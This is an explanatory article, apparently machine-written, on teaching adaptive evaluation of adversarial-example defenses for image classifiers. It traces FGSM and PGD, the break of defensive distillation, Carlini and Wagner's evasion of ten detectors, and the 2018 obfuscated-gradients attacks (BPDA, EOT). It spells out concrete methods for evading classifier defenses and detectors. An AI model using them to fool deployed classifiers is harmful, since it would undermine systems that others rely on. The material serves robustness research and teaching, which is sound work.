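# Teaching Adaptive Evaluation After the 2018 Break of Obfuscated-Gradient Defenses

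## Adversarial examples and the first defenses that hid their gradients, to 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the usual demonstration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog. People still see a dog, but the network labels it a hummingbird. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy demonstrated the effect on neural networks in 2013, and researchers soon proposed defenses. The slides of a 2017 talk by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, two security researchers at Berkeley, list 24 papers on the subject. Few of those defenses lasted. Researchers had mostly tested them with attacks that predated the defense, and an attacker who studied the defense first could usually get around it.

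Adaptive evaluation grew out of these failures. The evaluator assumes the attacker knows everything about the defense, designs an attack specifically against it, and reports how much accuracy remains. In the best-known demonstration, in 2018, three researchers broke most of a batch of newly accepted defenses. The practice has since appeared in guidelines and university courses. Nearly all the ideas behind it had been published by the end of 2017.

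### What the attacker may do and know

An image classifier takes a vector of pixel values $x$ and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities,

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, which is harder.

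Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much an attack changes an image with the three distances then in use: $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated distance. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale lets the attacker move every color value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Stating a budget makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, although none of these distances tracks human perception closely, and many real attackers have no reason to stay near an original image at all.

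A threat model defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes under which a defense is claimed to work. The two standard settings for knowledge are white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense, including the weights, and black-box, where the attacker can only query the model or use a substitute model.

White-box access gives an attacker less of an advantage over black-box access than it seems to. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent images of handwritten digits to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained a substitute model using only the labels they returned. They then attacked the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the hosted models. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of these images and the Google model 88.94%. The attack relies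 on transferability. An adversarial example for one model is often adversarial for another model trained on the same task, even one of a different kind.

Security engineers have a much older reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands, with only the key kept secret. Designs leak, and they are much harder to replace than keys. Applied to classifiers, Kerckhoffs' principle means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defense.

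The nearest thing to a cryptographic key in these defenses is fresh randomness drawn at prediction time, which even a white-box attacker cannot see in advance, but most early defenses had none. The model's weights are a poor candidate because an attacker can often do without them by using a substitute model.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require the best possible attack on every input, so any real attack gives only an upper bound.

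### FGSM and PGD

Training a network means computing the gradient of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how wrong the output is for input $x$ with true label $y$, and adjusting the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacks that matter most here instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

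$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot g$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient entry, which gives a gain of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions add up over hundreds or thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this simple step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

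Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, starting it from a random point within the budget. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on pixels between 0 and 1. These steps could move a pixel by up to 0.4 in total, more than the 0.3 between its original value and the edge of the allowed range.

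Both attacks depend on a useful gradient. The sign function discards magnitude, so a tiny gradient with the right signs works as well as a large one. But the sign of zero is zero, so if the computed gradient is exactly zero, FGSM returns the original image and PGD never leaves its starting point. If the gradient is noise, the attack moves in random directions. If the loss surface bends sharply near the input, the gradient there can point in a useless direction for a step of size ε. In all of these cases the attack fails even though adversarial examples may still exist.

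In 2016, the alternative to plain gradient descent was a set of hand-built heuristics, such as greedy rules for choosing which pixels to flip. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, says the main thing the original paper got right was insisting on plain gradient descent, because clever attacks on undefended networks proved very hard to adapt to defended ones. He also thinks his attack was too complicated and that PGD rightly replaced it.

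### Adversarial training, and what a failed attack is worth

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images it produces. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem when the functions are smooth. Real networks don't meet this smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily.

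The choice of inner attack strongly affects the robustness gained from adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow family of images FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

Their PGD-trained networks gave the results below. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. Its perturbation budget here is 8 on the 0–255 scale.

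| White-box attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Each column tests the same network, so changing the attack alone lowers the measured robust accuracy by 6 points on MNIST and by 10 on CIFAR-10. An author who had tested only with FGSM could have published 56.1% for the CIFAR-10 network without fabricating anything.

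One successful attack refutes the claim that a defense holds on that input. A failed attack may mean that the defense works or that the attack was poor, and the accuracy figure alone does not distinguish the two. A mathematical proof could establish robustness, but Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that proofs were much harder to carry out and that every attempt so far had relied on approximations. Researchers therefore used attacks to evaluate defenses.

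An earlier paper on adversarial training had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using FGSM alone, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The accuracy was that high only because FGSM is a weak attack. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, any ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then identify the digit.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss. They published the code and invited others to attack the models.

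### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any effect that leaves a model without useful gradients for an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. The term comes from Papernot and colleagues' black-box paper, whose plainest example is a nearest-neighbor classifier. This classifier gives an input the label of the closest training image, so it has no gradient to follow, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of itself.

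Adversarial training can also produce the effect if the training attack is weak. The same paper includes an MNIST model trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. FGSM with a budget of 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time when run directly on that model, and 71.25% of the time when run on a substitute and transferred. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and can also train a substitute, so a black-box attack that does better shows that the white-box attack was broken. The pattern reversed when the training budget was 0.3. At the same attack budget of 0.4, the direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time and the transferred attack 10.30%.

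Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the same thing in Inception v3, a large image classifier that earlier researchers had trained against a one-step attack. They plotted the model's loss along two directions from an image: the sign of the model's own gradient, and the sign of the gradient of a different network whose adversarial examples were known to transfer. The loss surface curved sharply near the image, and the local gradient was a poor guide to where the loss was high. A model can lower its loss on one-step adversarial examples by becoming robust, or by bending the loss surface near each training point until the one-step attack steps in the wrong direction. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum of the training problem, and training can reach it without anyone designing the masking.

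### Defensive distillation

The best-known case involved a defense with excellent published numbers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. Their method keeps the network the same size and changes the softmax by dividing the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature:

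$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The defender trains a first network at temperature $T$ and uses its probability outputs as new labels for the training images. These soft labels carry more information than the originals. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender trains a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$, then sets the temperature back to 1 for use.

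Papernot and colleagues tested the result with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which greedily selects up to 112 pixels to change. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate dropped from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

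They also offered an explanation based on the derivative of the softmax at temperature $T$, which has a factor of $1/T$. For fixed logits, a higher temperature therefore makes the output less sensitive to the input. They expected the network to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

Training changes the logits, which the argument treats as fixed. When the softmax divides the logits by 100, a network can still match its labels by learning logits 100 times larger, and this is what happened. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$.

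Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by 10 in an ordinary network. The softmax gives the second class a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, and the gradient of the softmax with respect to the logits is about the same size, which is large enough for an attack to use. Training at temperature 100 scales the gap to 1,000. Once the temperature returns to 1, the second class's probability and the gradient are both near $e^{-1000}$, roughly $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. (Double precision, which stops near $10^{-324}$, would not help.) Mathematically, the gradient is still nonzero and its signs are unchanged. An attacker can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax to restore the gap of 10 and a gradient of about $e^{-10}$, multiplied by a constant 1/100 that does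 not affect a step based only on the gradient's sign. Dividing all the logits by the same number preserves their order, so the predicted label stays the same.

Papernot and colleagues had found that 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ in the network distilled at $T = 100$, compared with 8 in the undistilled one. They interpreted this as a sign of a smoother model. Underflow is a better explanation, because they had set their software to 32-bit precision for speed, and $10^{-40}$ is below the range in which that format keeps full accuracy.

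### How distillation broke

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation in July 2016, with a modest repair to JSMA. The original attack had two versions, and distillation stopped them for different reasons. The version that used softmax outputs failed because the gradient vanished. The version that used logits avoided that problem but gave equal weight to every change in a logit, including changes for classes too improbable to affect the answer. Distillation made the logits a hundred times larger, which also magnified these irrelevant changes, so the attack failed to alter pixels that would have helped it.

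Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before taking gradients through the softmax, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. These changes raised the success rate on distilled MNIST networks from under 1% to 96.4%, with an average of 4.7% of the pixels changed. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They cautioned that this comparison is unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it strongly suggests that distillation had not added any protection.

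Their August paper went further and built attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. The $L_2$ version looks for a change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The term $f$ measures how far the logit of the target class $t$ falls below the highest other logit. A search over the constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and κ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the example. They compared seven candidates for $f$. The cross-entropy loss, which earlier papers had mostly suggested, performed worst, and the best candidate found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than it did.

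On distilled networks, these attacks succeeded on 100% of images, on both datasets and under all three distances. Distillation raised the average $L_2$ change needed for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where the change was still far too small to notice. They also repeated the original temperature experiment. With JSMA, success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the new $L_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without pushing adversarial examples farther away.

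*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that distillation also stops FGSM. Carlini and Wagner tried the division by $T$ with FGSM too, but the attack still failed, and they wrote that they could not explain why. Rounding to zero therefore accounts for much of the masking in distilled networks, but apparently not all of it.

Distilled networks still had adversarial examples. In the black-box paper, FGSM did badly when run directly on a distilled network, but when run on an undistilled substitute it produced images that the distilled network misclassified, whatever its temperature. Carlini and Wagner also transferred high-confidence examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one, reaching 100% success at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder. In May 2017 the defense's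 inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade it and proposed a variant.

The July paper advised designers to find out why an attack fails before being reassured by the failure. Attacks on distillation had failed because of a number format and a constant that anyone could divide out.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

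By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the same tests on the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers of this kind. Three methods trained a second network to recognize adversarial inputs. Three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variation. The rest used statistical comparisons, image blurring, or randomness inside the network.

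The tests differed in what the attacker knew. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. The original evaluations roughly matched the zero-knowledge test, which is the easiest to pass, and often used weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA.

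When Carlini and Wagner substituted their own stronger attack, six of the ten methods did markedly worse than their authors believed, even on that test. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

The other results are more instructive because some detectors scored high on the easy test and then failed badly. The distances below are average $L_2$ changes. Without a detector, the average is 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 for the inner-layer detector's CIFAR-10 classifier.

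| Detector | Data | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% detected | evaded every time, distance 2.26 |
| Separate yes/no network | MNIST | 98% detected | evaded every time, distance 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected | evaded, distance 0.227 |
| Blurring the input | MNIST | 80% of low-confidence examples neutralized | evaded, no added distance |
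| Dropout randomness | MNIST | 75% detected | evaded 98% of the time, distance 3.68 |

The method for evading a separate detector is simple enough to state. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an additional class. Its logit exceeds all the others exactly when the detector raises an alarm:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

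$Z_F$ holds the classifier's $N$ logits, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive for "adversarial". They then ran their ordinary attack on $G$, targeting one of the original $N$ classes. A successful attack evaded both the classifier and the detector. Blurring was even easier to attack, because averaging neighboring pixels amounts to adding a layer at the front of the network, and gradients pass through it.

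Keeping the trained parameters secret also gave almost no protection. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker and a defender separate halves of the training data and had each train a network with the extra "adversarial" class. Attacks built on the attacker's network transferred to the defender's 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same experiment needed on undefended networks.

A detector can also pass the easy test by responding to something irrelevant. One method looked for unusual weight on the last principal components. It worked on MNIST because it was detecting changes to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in natural images because the digits are centered, but which standard attacks set to faint nonzero values. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such empty border, natural and adversarial images no longer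 differed in these components. Another method rejected images that looked improbable given the training data, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more probable than the original images.

The dropout detector came closest to surviving. Dropout switches off random units in the network, and the detector runs an input through many random versions of the network and flags it if their answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which used a merged function like the one above, failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. If they had stopped there, the literature would have gained a defense supported by a white-box evaluation.

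Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the disagreement score, which used probabilities rather than logits, so its size varied too widely for any single constant $c$ to balance it. They dropped the merged function, sampled a set of fixed networks with different units switched off, and minimized the sum of the attack losses over all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion on CIFAR-10 rose fivefold, though people still could not see it, and Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defenses that was not completely broken. Attacks in 2018 again averaged over a defense's randomness, under the name expectation over transformation.

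A good evaluation therefore requires knowledge of the defense, but that knowledge is not enough. An evaluator who knows everything about a detector can still attack it with the obvious loss function, see the attack fail, and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

Carlini and Wagner's paper closes by advising researchers who propose defenses to use strong iterative attacks and to show that an attacker aware of the defense also fails. It also advises them to report false alarms along with detections, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. Carlini and Wagner remarked that much of this may seem obvious, but that most of the papers they had examined did none of it. They could not get code for seven of the ten methods, even by asking, and had to rebuild those defenses before attacking them.

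Their method for the white-box test was to construct and minimize a differentiable function that is low when an image fools both the classifier and the detector. This requires a differentiable defense, but several defenses that researchers submitted for publication that autumn had steps with no usable derivative.

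## 2018: how seven of nine new defenses were found to rely on obfuscated gradients

Those submissions went to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue for neural-network research, which announced its selections in January 2018. Three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, reported on a web page that he, Carlini and Wagner had broken the defenses in seven of the new papers. WIRED reported that March, in *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, that some of the broken work came from Google, Amazon and Stanford. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attributed all seven failures to defenses that deprived attacks of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper a best paper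 award that July.

### The nine papers and the rules of the test

In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR. They studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The study excluded two papers with provable guarantees and Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security. Athalye and colleagues do not name the thirteenth in their paper. The figure "seven of eight" comes from an early version of the study, which covered eight papers.

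The three researchers attacked each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen. If a paper claimed robustness to $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031 on pixels between 0 and 1, the attack stayed within 0.031, which is 8/256 and essentially the CIFAR-10 budget that Mądry and colleagues used. It is often easy to fool a defense with a change that is too faint to see but outside the stated budget, and the defender can then reply that nobody had claimed robustness to such changes. A successful attack within the budget shows that the claim was wrong and that the evaluation behind it was inadequate. The researchers assumed full white-box access, including knowledge of the distribution of any random values a defense used.

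The researchers used familiar attacks, PGD for $L_\infty$ budgets and Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack for $L_2$, and ran them until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they attacked 1,000 random images and chose a random target class for each, because labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman would not be a meaningful success. Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available at the time. The researchers released their own implementation of every defense, along with the attack on it.

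Budgets in the table are $L_\infty$ unless marked otherwise. The adversarial training figure comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the other claims are as Athalye and colleagues reported them.

| Defense | What it does | Data, budget | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% alone, 80% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
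| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet, smallest $L_2$ budget in the original paper | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbors | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | no success for the authors' own adaptive attack | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | no figure given | 0% |
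| Random resizing and padding | resizes and shifts the image at random | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the nearest one a generator can produce | MNIST, $L_2$ 0.005 | over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
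| Cascade adversarial training | trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The first seven defenses in the table relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues considered six of them completely broken and Defense-GAN partially broken. The published figures also ranked the defenses badly. On the same images and perturbation budget, thermometer encoding had the highest published accuracy under attack, 80%, compared with about 46% for plain adversarial training, but it ended up 17 points behind adversarial training.

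Gradient masking includes effects that arise during training, such as the curved loss surface that one-step adversarial training had produced in Inception v3. Athalye and colleagues reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily results from a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They described three forms, each of which requires a different change to the attack.

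### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. The usual cause is an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Other causes include numerical instability and operations that are mathematically differentiable but whose gradients don't point in a useful direction.

Many defenses of this kind put a filter $g$ in front of an ordinary trained classifier $f$ and return $f(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient of $f$ at $g(x)$ multiplied by the derivative of $g$. If $g$ rounds its input, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But a filter of this kind has to leave a normal image looking much as it did, or the classifier would stop working. So $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $g$ ought to be roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. Substituting it gives

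$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker passes the image through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered one.

Suppose the filter rounds a single pixel's value to one decimal, and the classifier behind it answers "A" above 0.55 and "B" below. The pixel starts at 0.58, which rounds to 0.6, so the answer is "A". With ε = 0.05, the attacker may choose any value from 0.53 to 0.63. Every value between 0.55 and 0.65 rounds to 0.6, so the true gradient at 0.58 is zero and FGSM returns the pixel unchanged. If the attacker instead replaces the filter with the identity when computing the gradient, they get the classifier's gradient at 0.6, where the loss for "A" rises as the value falls. A full step down gives 0.53, which the real filter rounds to 0.5, so the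 classifier answers "B".

PGD with steps of 0.01 also succeeds, although at 0.57 and 0.56 the filter still returns 0.6 and the loss does not change. The stand-in keeps giving the same direction, and the class flips at 0.54. If the budget were only 0.02, every permitted value would round to 0.6 and this pixel would be safe. The true gradient is zero in both cases, so an evaluator cannot use it to tell them apart.

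The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works for any layer $f^i$ that lacks a useful gradient, anywhere in a network. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$, runs the forward pass through the real $f^i$, and sends the gradient back through $g$. Researchers already used the case $g(x) = x$, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks. The approximate gradients make each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

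The attack has to run the actual defense in the forward pass and use the differentiable approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. This optimizes the images against a model without the defense, so they may not fool the defended model.

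Chuan Guo and colleagues had proposed five filters for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of color levels, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the image. Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, while image quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from clean images. The strongest filters kept over 60% accuracy under the attacks in the original paper. BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in defeated the color reduction and JPEG compression. The two rebuilding methods are random as well as non-differentiable, so the attack on them also had to average over the randomness. Accuracy against the strongest filter fell to 0%, and every image was classified as its assigned target class. The attack paper gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table, though the text identifies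 it as the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered.

The paper on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, was the one in the sample whose authors insisted that they were not proposing a defense. They did present LID as a way of detecting adversarial examples that was hard to evade. It describes how an input's distances to its neighbors grow:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)},$$

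where $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest clean example in a batch, measured inside the network. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had markedly higher values than natural images. Ma and colleagues had even tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high LID to the attacker's loss, and it never succeeded.

The penalty is differentiable, but its gradient only describes how to change the distances to the current neighbors. As the image moves, other examples become the nearest ones, and the original direction is no longer right. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the classifier without the detector and optimizing for high-confidence mistakes. At ε = 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. Together, these figures imply that about 5% of images were either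 correctly classified or flagged, which matches the summary table, although the table gives the budget as 0.031. High LID may therefore have been a by-product of the attacks that Ma and colleagues tested rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, from a group at Google, made the most ambitious claim on CIFAR-10 and had a sensible theory behind it. If networks are vulnerable because they respond too linearly to their inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014, then a designer could break the linearity at the input. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each color value $x$ with a vector of $l$ entries,

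$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l.$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A small change in the pixel either leaves the vector unchanged or flips an entry.

Since PGD cannot follow a gradient through this step, Buckman and colleagues built an attack for discrete inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They also trained networks against it, as Mądry and colleagues had done with PGD, using seven attack steps per batch. They reported raising the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Most earlier papers had not evaluated their defenses with an iterative attack written specifically for them.

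The thermometer encoding paper also reported a transfer attack, in which adversarial examples generated on a standard adversarially trained model reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have done the same, so the paper's own results already showed that 80% was too high an estimate of robustness and that LS-PGA was evidently missing adversarial examples.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function resembling the encoding. They used

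$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises with the excess. The paper gives the relation between the two as $\tau(x)_k = \mathrm{floor}(\hat\tau(x)_k)$, which is a slip. For $x = 0.66$ the ramp's values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding these down gives ten zeros. Rounding them up gives 1111110000, so the identity holds with a ceiling in place of the floor. The slip does no harm to the attack, because the forward pass uses the true encoding and the ramp only supplies derivatives. Its slope is 1 at every threshold the pixel has passed and 0 at the rest. For $x = 0.66$, the backward pass therefore adds up the network's gradients on the first six entries and uses the sum as the gradient for the pixel.

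Without adversarial training, a thermometer network kept 50% accuracy against LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. Against BPDA, it kept 0% at the same budget and 1% at half that budget, no better than an undefended network. With adversarial training, the researchers first reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA.

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at the same budget without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the training attack. Training against LS-PGA taught the network to withstand LS-PGA but did little to prepare it for a stronger attack. Networks trained on FGSM examples had failed against PGD in the same way, but FGSM had been chosen deliberately to save computation. Here the encoding had broken the strong attack, so the designers had to both train and test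 with a weaker replacement, and their tests missed the weakness that training had left.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defenses make random choices at prediction time, either inside the network or by altering the image before it enters the network, so the gradient changes from run to run. An attacker who uses a single gradient learns how to fool the network under one set of random choices, but the defense makes new ones when it classifies the attacker's image.

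The remedy is to attack the average. Athalye had developed expectation over transformation (EOT) with other colleagues in 2017, for a different purpose: making adversarial objects that still work when a camera sees them from another angle. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the attacker optimizes the expected output, whose gradient is the expected gradient:

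$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At each step, the attacker draws $n$ fresh transformations, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients. Suppose raising a certain pixel helps the attack in 60% of draws and hurts it by the same amount in the other 40%. The gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign for that pixel 40% of the time, but the average over 100 draws has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

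Stochastic activation pruning, by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, is related to the dropout detector that had nearly withstood attack in 2017. It randomly switches off units in each layer, with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations, and scales up the rest to compensate. The designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues added up the gradients from ten random runs at each step of their attack. They also had to handle gradients that became extremely large because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

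Because a randomized defense's results can vary by chance between runs, the researchers also used a stricter test of the attack, counting an image as adversarial only if the network misclassified it in all ten runs. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

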